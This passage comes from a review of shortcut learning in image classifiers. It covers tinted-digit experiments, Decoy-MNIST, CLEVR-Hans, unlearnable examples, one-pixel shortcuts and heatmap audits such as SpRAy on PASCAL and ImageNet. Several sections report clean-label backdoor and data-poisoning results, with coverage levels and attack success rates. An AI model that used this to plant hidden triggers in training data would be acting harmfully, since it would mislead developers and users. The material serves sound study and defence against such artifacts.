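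At any given coverage, a network should rely more on the mark when the core task is harder. In the table, 20% coverage has a larger effect when the rest of the picture is uninformative than 100% coverage does when the rest is nearly decisive. Which images carry the mark should also matter, since a mark on the hardest 20% of a class gets more weight than one on the easiest 20%. The accounts differ about longer training. If the marked images are all easy, the largest-margin argument implies that relative reliance on the mark slowly declines, whereas under gradient starvation a core feature that the network has failed to learn stays unlearned.

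## Controlled experiments: planting an artifact in one class

In theory, a network should rely more on a mark when its coverage is higher, when it is easier to see, and when the images that carry it are hard to classify. Natural artifacts are poorly suited to testing this because researchers don't control their coverage, and they often come with other differences, such as a different camera. Researchers therefore plant a known mark in some or all of the training images of one class and train a network in the usual way. Then they change only the mark in the test images. Adding it to images of other classes (the insertion test) shows whether the mark is enough to make the network predict the marked class. Leaving it off images of its own class shows whether the network can still classify them correctly.

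### Tinted digits

Anders and colleagues ran a simple version of this experiment on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits in white on black. They made ten copies of the dataset, one for each digit from 0 to 9. In each copy, every image of the chosen digit had a 20% chance of receiving a tint, and all other digits stayed white. Each digit had its own colour. Since each digit has about 6,000 training images, the tint appeared in roughly 1,200 of the 60,000 training images in each copy. They then trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, on each copy.

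The networks were tested on two sets of images. In the first, 20% of the images of the one digit were tinted, as in training, and all the networks scored about 99%. In the second, every image of every digit was tinted. A network that ignored colour would still score 99% on this set, while one that used only colour would give the same digit every time and score about 10%.

The results covered almost this whole range, from networks that lost little accuracy to others that fell to about 10%. When the tinted digit was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, accuracy was below 30%, and the network strongly tended to output that digit for anything tinted. With tinted 8s, the network also mistook many other digits for 8s when they were tinted. With tinted 1s, it made fewer mistakes of this kind. When the tinted digit was 2 or 4, the network had barely learned the colour, if at all.

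Two of the ten networks made little or no use of the tint, even though it was strictly class-specific and easy to see. This is evidence against the claim that networks always take the shortcut. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), for example, states that a network "would rely on every accessible feature to minimize the training loss".

In Anders and colleagues' worst cases, the tint overrode the shape of nearly every digit, even though they had expected a class-specific artifact to have a much weaker influence than a backdoor trigger. Yet the networks scored only about 0.02 percentage points higher on the realistic test than on untinted digits. That is about two images in a test set of 10,000, too small a gain for a developer to have noticed the shortcut from it.

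It is less clear why some networks learned the colour and others did not. The comparison between digits used one network per digit, and each digit had its own colour, so the cause could be the digit, the colour or the random starting weights. The share of images whose predicted label changes to the marked class is a better measure of the shortcut than the drop in accuracy. The network trained with tinted 2s also did worse on tinted images, but its errors did not concentrate on the 2, so some of its drop in accuracy may have come from unfamiliar colours.

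### Varying coverage and strength

Studies of data poisoning report this share for several levels of coverage. In a clean-label attack, unlike the usual backdoor attack, the attacker marks only images of the target class and leaves their labels correct, so the training set has the same structure as one with a natural class-specific artifact. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, write that the attacker wants the network to treat the mark as sufficient for the class but not necessary. They argue that the network will not pick up the mark if coverage is too low and will not learn the real features of the class if coverage is too high.

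Their mark on MNIST was a background that brightened from left to right, too slightly for a person to notice. They added it to 20%, 30% or 40% of the training images of one digit, then to test images of the other nine digits. The table gives the percentage of those test images that the network classified as the digit marked in training. For the lower half of the table, the mark was twice as strong in the test images as in training.

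| Mark in the test images | Coverage | Digit 2 | Digit 4 | Digit 7 | Digit 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 20% | 77 | 23 | 28 | 67 | 49 |
| As in training | 30% | 71 | 67 | 49 | 73 | 65 |
| As in training | 40% | 85 | 69 | 70 | 91 | 79 |
| Twice as strong | 20% | 91 | 34 | 45 | 86 | 64 |
| Twice as strong | 30% | 88 | 86 | 77 | 88 | 85 |
| Twice as strong | 40% | 96 | 88 | 86 | 99 | 92 |

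The mean rises with coverage, as the theory predicts, and the stronger mark has more effect in every cell. The effect fell off quickly below 20% coverage, whereas attacks that change the labels can succeed by marking 1–4% of the samples. Accuracy on unmarked test images stayed above 97% throughout the table, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, even where the mark made the model assign 91% of the other digits to the marked class.

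The same faint ramp worked much better on some digits than on others, so differences in the mark can't explain all of the spread that Anders and colleagues found. The choice of digit doesn't seem to fully explain it either. The tint on the 2 had little effect in their experiment, but here the 2 was the most affected digit at 20% coverage. Chance probably plays a part too. The rate for the 2 drops from 77% to 71% as coverage rises from 20% to 30%, and it is hard to see why more marked images would weaken the association. A single training run at one level of coverage is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly a network will rely on a mark.

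Barni and colleagues also tried 16 classes of German traffic signs. Their tests confirmed that a brightness ramp is hard to detect in textured photographs, so they used a faint pattern of waves instead and added it to 20% of the images in one class. Clean accuracy was above 95% for every class. The network learned the pattern, but in many cases the pattern changed the prediction only when it was considerably stronger in the test image than in training. Marking a larger share of the class did not help much. A mark's prominence therefore depends on the images it is added to as well as on the mark itself. When the marked class was the 50 speed limit, the other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to turn into it. This would be expected if the mark adds a certain amount to its class's score, because a similar-looking sign already has a fairly high score for that class.

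### When the marked images are hard to classify

On photographs, a mark can have little effect even at moderate coverage. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as birds and ships. Of the target classes they tried, only one passed 50% on the insertion test at 25% coverage. They argue that the network can classify a correctly labelled bird by its visible features, so training does little to make it associate the pattern with birds.

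They then made the marked images harder to classify. The changes were small enough that a person would still agree with the label, but they weakened or confused the features that a network would use. Trained on these images, the network learned to use the mark. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper about a defence, reports results for one version of the method, in which the attacker blends each image slightly towards another class before marking it. With 25% of the target class marked, and before the defence was applied, the insertion test succeeded on 61% of images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and on 93% in CIFAR-10.

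The two papers may have used different training methods, so the gap between their results does not precisely measure the effect of difficulty. But its direction supports the prediction that a mark on the hardest images of a class gets more weight than one on the easiest. Coverage alone may therefore be a misleading guide to the influence of a natural artifact. A watermark from a website with blurred or badly lit pictures could have more influence than an equally common one from a professional photographer.

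### Decoy-MNIST

At full coverage, a network no longer has to learn core features for the unmarked images of the class, because there are none.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset called Decoy-MNIST by putting a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of every MNIST image. In the training set, the shade was 255 − 25y for digit y, so each 0 had a white patch and each 9 a very dark one. The training set therefore has ten marks, one for each class, and every image carries the mark for its class. In the test set, the shades were random. A small network without convolutions reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set. On ordinary MNIST, the same kind of network reached 98% in training and 96% in testing.

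The patch lowered the network's test accuracy by about 41 percentage points to 55%, still far above the 10% it would get from the shade alone. If the test shades were drawn evenly from the same ten, one image in ten would have the right shade by luck, and accuracy on the others would be about 50%. So the network learned a good deal about the shapes of digits, although it could have classified the training set without them. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) gives part of the reason, which is that the decoy rule is not simple, nor is the digit rule complex. To use the patch, a network has to find it in one of four corners and tell apart ten greys. This fits with simplicity bias.

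Later papers have used the name Decoy-MNIST for different datasets. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a patch in all four corners and reports 98.7% accuracy without decoys and 72.5% with them. The type of network and the length of training also changed, so these results don't show whether four patches mislead a network more than one. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), the decoy is a coloured area beside the digit, and the two swap places at random. That paper's results disagreed with earlier ones, probably because of such changes in the data. Accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same version of the dataset.

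Ross and colleagues also ran a much smaller test in which neither rule was an artifact. Their images had 5 by 5 pixels, and either of two rules determined the class perfectly, one about the four corners and the other about three pixels in the top row. The network learned the corner rule from every random start they tried. Some preferences between features are evidently stable across random starts, even if reliance on a tint or a faint ramp varies a lot.

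### CLEVR-Hans

In the digit datasets, a person can see the mark as a separate thing or at least as an odd colour. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, wanted a case where the misleading feature belongs to an object that the network is supposed to look at. Their dataset, CLEVR-Hans, consists of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. In the version with three classes, the rules are as follows:

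| Class | Rule that defines it | Extra feature in training and validation | In the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The cube has a random colour |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | No change |

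Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. A standard convolutional network scored 99.55% on the validation set, which had the same extra features as the training set, and 70.34% on the test set. In a version with seven classes, four of them with extra features, the scores were 96.09% on the validation set and 84.50% on the test set.

The loss of accuracy in the three-class version came mainly from the grey cube. The metal sphere caused no apparent difficulty, even though it also had full coverage. If the network classified classes 2 and 3 almost perfectly, the average accuracy of 70.34% implies that it recognised only about 11% of class 1. It had learned a rule that required the cube to be grey. One plausible reason for the difference is that the grey was easier to detect, since colour fills the whole surface of a large cube, while the material of a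 small sphere shows mainly in its reflections. Stammer and colleagues likewise suspect that the network detected materials poorly.

Another model first converts the scene into a table of each object's shape, size, colour and material, and then classifies the table. It did better on the test set, at 81.71%, but recognised only 53% of class 1. Even with colour and shape in separate columns, the model came to depend on colour.

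Unlike a strict class-specific artifact, the large grey cube in CLEVR-Hans is not necessarily exclusive to class 1, because images of other classes may contain some of the objects from class 1's rule. The test removes the extra feature from its own class, so it measures whether the network needs the feature, but not how many scenes of other classes would change to class 1 if someone added a grey cube.

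### Data that networks cannot learn from

Some researchers plant a mark in every image of a class to make a dataset useless for training. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people publish photographs without companies being able to train on them. In the class-wise version of their method, every image in a class receives the same noise pattern, which people don't notice because it changes no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. The researchers designed the pattern to bring the training error close to zero, so that a model has little left to learn from the pictures.

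Marking all ten classes of CIFAR-10 in this way, each with its own noise pattern, cut ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 94.95% to 16.42%. On a more detailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 76.52% to 2.70%. These networks needed the noise to classify accurately, and the noise was also sufficient to determine their answers. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) found that when the noise and the picture belonged to different classes, a ResNet-18 trained on such data predicted the class of the noise.

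Huang and colleagues then marked only the birds, the case closest to a natural artifact with full coverage. The network assigned almost all unmarked birds in the test set to other classes, while the other nine classes were hardly affected. Because birds are one class in ten, overall accuracy falls by at most about ten points, and it would not fall at all on a held-out set with the same marks. In another experiment, they added noise from the same procedure to every training photograph of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of 10,575 people. The network recognised unmarked photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

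Random noise also prevented the network from learning useful features if every image in a class had the same noise pattern, but it acted more slowly than a specially designed pattern. After about 15 passes through the data, the network could still classify clean images reasonably well, but further training made it worse. Stopping training early would have avoided most of the damage.

Wu and colleagues reduced the mark to a single pixel. For each class of CIFAR-10, they set one pixel to a fixed colour in all the training images, choosing a position and colour that stood out from the pictures in that class. The clean accuracy that remained was as follows:

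| Network | Trained on clean images | Trained with one marked pixel per class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% |
| CVT-7-4, a small vision transformer | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CCT-7-3×1, a small vision transformer | 88.98% | 17.95% |

Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of a picture directly instead of working up from small neighbourhoods, did little better than the convolutional networks. Larger networks were not consistently better either. Within one family, networks with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights kept 15–22% accuracy. A ResNet-18 that had first learned CIFAR-10 from clean images also ended with a poor solution when training continued on the marked ones. It already had the core features, so the problem is not only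 that networks learn the pixel first. This is weak evidence about current pretrained models, though, because the network was small and had seen only the same 50,000 photographs.

### Partial and full coverage

Huang and colleagues found that clean accuracy dropped sharply near full coverage rather than falling steadily as coverage rose. They applied the class-wise noise to a random share of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on the mixture. For comparison, they trained another network on the unmarked images alone.

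| Share of images with the noise | Clean accuracy, trained on all images | Clean accuracy, trained on unmarked images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 16.42% | – |

At 80% coverage, the network learns to recognise most objects from the 10,000 unmarked images. The other 40,000 add less than three percentage points to its accuracy, but would have added more than ten without the noise. This resembles gradient starvation.

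Huang and colleagues regard the high accuracy at partial coverage as a limitation, because the noise no longer stops anyone from training a good model. For a developer worried about shortcuts, partial coverage is more dangerous than full coverage because a clean test set may completely miss the model's reliance on the mark, as in the digit experiments of Barni and colleagues. With full coverage, a clean test set can reveal that reliance.

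Not all planted noise behaves this way. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), replacing half the training images with altered ones lowered accuracy from 95.12% to 69.68%. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, so the altered images did harm rather than merely adding nothing. As the title indicates, the method targets the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve, so its noise may do more than mark the class. The drop between 80% and 100% was found with class-wise noise and may not occur with every alteration of the training data.

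Data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training, can turn full coverage into partial coverage. One method, Cutout, blanks out a random square, which sometimes removes the marked pixel. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Cutout raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 15.56% to 61.68%. Adding RandAugment, which randomly changes geometry and colour, raised it to 79.70%. Marking more pixels made the mark harder to cover completely, and with four marked pixels, clean accuracy under Cutout was 20.15%.

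Cutout helped much less against the whole-image noise, where accuracy reached only 25.83%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small changes chosen to make it err, restored accuracy to 83.02% with the whole-image noise but left it at 11.08% with the single pixel. A measure that weakens one kind of artifact can therefore do little against another. None of these accuracies measures how the networks would respond to the mark in another class, so a recovery in accuracy on clean images doesn't prove that they have stopped relying on it.

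### What planted marks can and cannot establish

Planting a mark lets researchers separate its effect on the image from the effect of training with it. Wu and colleagues trained a network on clean images, then tested it on the same images with marked pixels added. It classified 99.52% of them correctly, so the pixels do not make the images harder to recognise. The researchers then applied the pixel changes from some images to other images. A network trained with the marked pixels predicted the pixel's class for 72.43% of these combinations, while the clean network did so for 9.82%, about the rate expected by chance. The networks differed in whether their training images had the pixels, so the training caused the reliance on them. Heatmaps of a natural watermark cannot provide this comparison, because nobody has the same dataset without the watermark.

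The experiments are less informative about how strong natural artifacts are. Huang and colleagues designed their noise to be easy to learn, and Wu and colleagues chose pixels that stood out. A photographer's watermark isn't designed to be easy for a network to learn, and training crops may cut it off. The tint on the digits covered every stroke, and most natural marks cover less. But digits are easy to classify, and the theory predicts that networks rely more on a mark when the core task is hard. A natural mark may also come with other signs of its source, such as a certain kind of lighting, and a network could rely on all of them. We can't tell from the planted marks which of these differences matters most.

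These experiments also did little to test exclusivity. Researchers mainly varied coverage, and apart from the possible grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans, the marks were strictly class-specific. In a real collection, a few images of other classes may carry the mark, and the logistic regression example suggests that even ten such images could eventually limit the mark's weight. A useful next experiment would be to add these images a few at a time and measure how quickly a deep network's reliance on the mark falls.

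An experimenter who marks 20% of a class chooses both to add the artifact and how many images carry it. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many public datasets contain such artifacts, or what share of a class they usually mark. Estimating either requires looking through the images in those datasets.

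## Audits of public image datasets and the models trained on them

Auditors examine an existing dataset, and usually a network trained on it, for signs that the network relies on something other than the objects in the pictures. They don't know in advance which artifacts the dataset contains, or whether it contains any.

### The tag on the horse pictures

For years, researchers compared classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Classifiers must identify which of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and sofas, appear in each photograph. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used heatmaps to compare two classifiers on this task. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that measures local patterns of light and dark all over the picture, summarises how they differ from a learned set of typical patterns, and feeds the summary to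 a linear classifier. The other was a deep convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs.

The score for each class was average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain the object above those that don't.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
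| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The older Fisher vector classifier seemed almost as good as the network at recognising horses. But its heatmaps centred on the bottom-left corner, where some pictures had a small copyright tag, while the network's centred on the horse and rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found such tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse pictures, in both the training and the test set. The tagged pictures came from one horse-themed website, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

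When the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. The bright corner disappeared from its heatmap, and the rest of the map stayed the same. Since erasing the tag was enough to change the classifier's answer, its original answer was right for the wrong reason even on the strict definition. In the reverse test, described earlier, adding the tag to a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse. Erasing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction or heatmap.

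These edits were made to single pictures, so they don't show what share of predictions depended on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found some evidence across the whole test set by splitting the horse images into those with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a much larger share of the tagged horses, while the network did about equally well on both groups.

The same kind of comparison can mislead. Both classifiers did better on horse pictures with hurdles than on those without, and from these scores alone an auditor would have concluded that both used the hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps did lie on the hurdles, but the network's lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Many of the hurdle pictures show a horse from the front in mid-jump, a pose that may be easy for the network to recognise.

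### Why the network ignored the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier describes the whole picture, three strips of it and its four quarters separately, so a mark that is always near the same corner has its own input features. This makes the tag highly "available", in Hermann and colleagues' sense. The network had already learned animal features from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, and only needed to adapt them to PASCAL's categories.

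The comparison doesn't isolate either reason. The network's PASCAL training used the 2012 edition, while the Fisher vector classifier's used the 2007 edition. The network also received images of 227 by 227 pixels, while the older classifier received them at up to 480 pixels on the longer side, which makes small lettering easier to detect. Bach and colleagues nevertheless concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the actual object and ignore its context. A more systematic search through the same network's heatmaps soon revealed an exception.

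### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Nobody can carefully examine thousands of heatmaps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts them into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. It handles one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class, showing what contributed to that class's score.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the contributions within each cell.
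3. Link each heatmap to the k others most similar to it. The researchers set k to the logarithm of the number of images. The result is a graph, a network of points and links.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph to estimate how many clusters it contains, and assign each heatmap to one.
5. Look at pictures from each cluster and decide what the classifier was using.

The fourth step, which gives the method its name, uses the graph's Laplacian, the matrix L = D − W. Here W is a table with a 1 wherever two heatmaps share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and D is a diagonal table of how many links each heatmap has. If we give each heatmap i a number fᵢ, then fᵀLf is the sum of (fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all links. This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. If the graph has several unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number without adding to the sum, so L has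 one eigenvalue of zero for each piece.

Suppose there are six heatmaps in two groups of three, with every pair inside a group linked and no links between the groups. The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian L are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. Adding one link between the groups changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second is still small, and the jump after it (the eigengap) still indicates two clusters. The eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a few coordinates, called its spectral embedding. Heatmaps from the same cluster lie close together in this embedding, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate the clusters. In practice, the researchers used a version of L that adjusts for the number of links each heatmap has.

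For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the method indicated four clusters. Two were the rider and hurdle groups mentioned earlier. The other two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, probably because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same square puts the tag in different cells. When the researchers ran the same procedure on the photographs themselves, they found only one dense group. The tag covers so few pixels that it barely affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the heatmaps of a classifier that depends on it.

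The method also found a shortcut that the deep network used for the class "aeroplane". The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this produced smooth blue bands above and below the photograph. One cluster of heatmaps was bright on these bands. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

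They tested the finding by changing only how they made the pictures square. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky-blue padding lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, uniform padding in a suitable colour raised the score. Padding at the top and bottom, which about 3,800 of these pictures needed, had more effect than padding at the sides.

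This artifact is not strictly class-specific, since the preprocessing padded pictures of every class. The padding copied smooth blue from real sky into bands where the camera had recorded nothing. The network did not mainly depend on these bands to recognise aeroplanes. Still, the developers introduced the cue after the collection was finished, so an audit of the original photographs could not have found it.

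### Ranking a thousand classes

A person can read the eigenvalues for each of 20 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score that ranks the classes by how clearly their heatmaps fall into separate groups. They applied it to VGG-16, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

Anders and colleagues base their separability score for a class, τ, on Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them. In one dimension, suppose one cluster has points at −1 and 1 and another has points at 9 and 11. The cluster averages are 0 and 10 and the overall average is 5, so the squared distances of the cluster averages from the overall average add up to 50. The squared distances of the points from their own cluster averages add up to 4, so the ratio is 12.5. If the second cluster moves to 1 and 3, the ratio drops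 to 0.5. With more dimensions, the analysis first finds the directions in which this ratio is largest. Anders and colleagues cluster each class's spectral embedding in several ways, compute a normalised version of the ratio for each clustering, and average the results to get τ.

They then looked at pictures from the outlying clusters. The class "laptop" stood out in the ranking because of a cluster of nearly identical images of the same computer-drawn lid, shown from the same angle with different designs printed on it. "Carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. Other clusters showed garbage trucks with a watermark at the bottom left, mountain bikes inside a grey border with a watermark, and jigsaw puzzles with the same pattern of cutting lines. In "stole", a class for a kind of shawl, one cluster had high relevance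 on the heads of shop mannequins and another on the rounded corners of the image.

To find which cluster contributes most to a class's score, Anders and colleagues removed one cluster at a time and recomputed τ. The top contributor isn't always an artifact. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most, out of 32, were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the researchers count as an artifact. The clusters for "swimming trunks" separated best in an intermediate layer of the network, while the laptop lid and the mountain-bike border separated best at the input. A search using only pixel heatmaps could therefore have missed the upper bodies.

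### Checking the ranking

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues examined the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They judged whether each class had a likely artifact, then measured how well τ separated the classes with artifacts from those without within each set. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen class with an artifact has a higher τ than a randomly chosen class without one. A value of 0.5 is chance level. The area was high for the top 20 and close to chance in the other two sets, where artifacts were sporadic.

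The high area shows that the order within the top 20 is informative. For somebody deciding where to look first, it matters more that artifacts are scarce elsewhere, because a search of the top classes will find more of them. But the area can be computed only for a set that contains at least one class with a likely artifact and at least one without. At least one of the 20 highest-ranked classes therefore had no likely artifact, and at least one of the 20 lowest had one, so a low score does not rule out an artifact.

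The 63 random classes could also have given an estimate of how common artifacts are across ImageNet, but "sporadic" is too vague for that. Any estimate would also depend on who did the labelling. Anders and colleagues based their labels on ImageNet's class descriptions and their own view of what the pictures should show, a judgement they call subjective. The people who checked the ranking had also designed it. Independent labellers who didn't know the scores would have made the check stronger, and the cases they disagreed on would also have been useful.

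Some of the artifacts listed above are clearer cases than others. A watermark has nothing to do with cartons. Stoles are often displayed on mannequins, but a stole without one is still a stole. A cutting pattern is a large part of what makes something a jigsaw puzzle, so a person shown a photograph of a dog with cutting lines over it might reasonably call it a jigsaw puzzle of a dog.

### How much the ImageNet artifacts matter

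A cluster of heatmaps suggests that a network uses an artifact, but it doesn't show how often the artifact changes a prediction. Anders and colleagues measured this by pasting artifacts into every validation picture from 100 classes. They tested VGG-16 after ten more passes through unmodified training pictures from those classes.

| Class | Artifact pasted into all pictures | Effect on accuracy |
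|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Cutting pattern | Collapse |
| Carton | Chinese characters in the middle | Clear loss |
| Stole | Mannequin head | Smaller loss |
| Garbage truck | Watermark at the bottom left | Slight loss |
| Carton | Latin-letter watermark at the bottom right | Slight loss |
| Stole | Rounded corners | Little or none |

The Chinese characters are the best evidence here of reliance on a natural class-specific artifact. They are irrelevant to cartons, and pasting them into pictures of other things made the network considerably less accurate. The jigsaw result is larger but harder to interpret, because the cutting lines across the picture may hide part of the object, and "jigsaw puzzle" is not clearly a wrong answer if the altered picture really looks like one. As with the tinted digits, the share of predictions that changed to the artifact's class would be a better measure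 than accuracy.

The rounded corners occur in only a few pictures, all of which show the same person wearing the same blue stole. The cluster could have formed because of the corners, the stole or the person, and we can't determine which from the pictures alone.

The second carton watermark, from the shopping site Alibaba, also appears in many other ImageNet classes. In the logistic regression described earlier, marked images from other classes push the mark's weight back down, so a mark with low exclusivity should have little effect on predictions. As expected, the Alibaba watermark had little effect, while the Chinese characters on images of the same class had a clear effect.

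But the two carton watermarks also differ in size and position. Anders and colleagues point out that the Alibaba mark is small and near the edge, where the random crops used in training would often cut it off. The garbage-truck watermark is also in a corner and had only a slight effect, although Anders and colleagues treat it as specific to its class. A small mark in a corner may therefore have little effect even if it appears in only one class. The contrast between the carton watermarks fits the theory, but it would be much better evidence if they had been the same size and in the same place.

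### Several shortcuts in one dataset

SpRAy groups heatmaps by any difference between them, and people have to work out which groups are shortcuts. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, narrow the comparison to an attribute that the auditor already suspects, such as the background in bird pictures. They use three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second, the reference network, learns the same task from data in which the attribute is approximately balanced. The third learns to predict the attribute from the same data.

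For each image, they divide the heatmaps of all three networks into a grid and rank the cells by relevance. Let u, v and w be the rankings for the audited network, the attribute network and the reference network. They use linear regression to remove from u and v whatever w can predict, then correlate what remains:

ρ = corr(u given w, v given w).

If ρ is high, the audited network and the attribute network differ from the reference in similar places, which suggests that the audited network uses the attribute. Each cell's share of ρ is the product of the two standardised remainders in that cell, so the method also gives a map of where the two networks agree. The product is also positive when both networks give a cell less relevance than expected, so a positive cell is not always one that the audited network relied on.

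An earlier version of the method combined the rankings from the whole dataset into one map. Achara and colleagues keep a map for each image and cluster the maps. They did this for face photographs, bird pictures and three medical datasets, with both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found several distinct spatial patterns within each dataset. The groups differed in their error rates and in which people or subgroups they contained. Some groups contained a large share of the network's errors, so the grouping can help an auditor decide which images to examine. A single average map would have hidden these differences, just as averaging over all ImageNet cartons would blur two watermarks in different places.

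The method is particularly hard to apply to strictly class-specific artifacts. Balancing the attribute across two classes requires images of both classes with the artifact, but no images of the other class have it. Removing the marked images balances the data but leaves no examples from which the attribute network can learn the artifact. An auditor would have to collect or create marked images of the other class, and so would already have to know what the mark looks like. SpRAy does not require this knowledge, which is an advantage in a first search.

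### Traces that no one can see

The artifacts described so far are visible once somebody points them out. Cameras and image software also leave faint patterns in the pixels that people don't normally notice. Stojnić and colleagues, whose experiment with planted compression settings was described earlier, also measured how strongly such settings are associated with image content in existing datasets.

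The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, to measure the association between an image's class and its JPEG compression settings in ImageNet. It was 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. Both values are low, and sampling noise could account for part of them. If class and compression settings were independent, the uncorrected statistic would be roughly the square root of the ratio of classes to images, which is about 0.03 for the smaller dataset and 0.04 for the larger. However, a network trained on the original ImageNet was better at identifying compression settings than one trained after the researchers had assigned the settings at random, which suggests that the association is real.

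Even with an overall value this low, a few classes can have settings of their own. Measured alone, a mark on 20% of the images in one ImageNet class and nowhere else would have a V of about 0.45, but it would barely change a single V computed over every setting and class.

To test whether the traces affect predictions, Stojnić and colleagues used a classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation. In one condition, the test image had the same compression as the reference images of its own class. In the other, it had the same compression as the images of all other classes. The difference in accuracy between the conditions measures how much compression interferes with classification by content. For all four types of network, this difference was larger in versions trained on ImageNet-21k than in versions trained on the standard ImageNet.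 The training methods also differed slightly, so the stronger association between compression and class may not be the only cause.

The researchers then studied Re-LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. About 40 million of the images still had camera data attached. The researchers sorted these into 6,238 topics by caption and found that camera settings varied with topic. Pictures of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They made three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between topic and camera data was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained the same kind of network on each. The network trained on the subset with the strongest association was the most affected by camera differences and the worst at recognising content. The subsets were the same size, so the amount of data can't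 explain the result. However, the researchers created the strongest association by limiting each camera setting to its 40 most common topics, which may also have made the pictures less varied.

These traces may not all be artifacts. Photographers use long lenses for football because the players are far away, so the focal length depends partly on what is in the picture. Compression settings usually depend on the website or software that handled the file, which makes them more like a watermark. Unlike a watermark, compression affects the whole picture, so a heatmap has no particular region to highlight. An audit that relies on heatmaps could therefore easily miss the effect even if every heatmap were accurate (a later section discusses heatmap accuracy).

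### Pretraining and scale

Many classifiers now start from a network that somebody else trained on a large image collection, often without class labels. If that network learned to represent images with a certain watermark as similar, a classifier later trained on top of it can learn to rely on the watermark from a small labelled dataset in which it happens to appear in only one class. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that predictions right for the wrong reasons are widespread in models trained without labels, and traces much of the problem to the learning methods' built-in preferences for certain features. If so, cleaning the labelled data would not be enough, because the preference is already in the representation.

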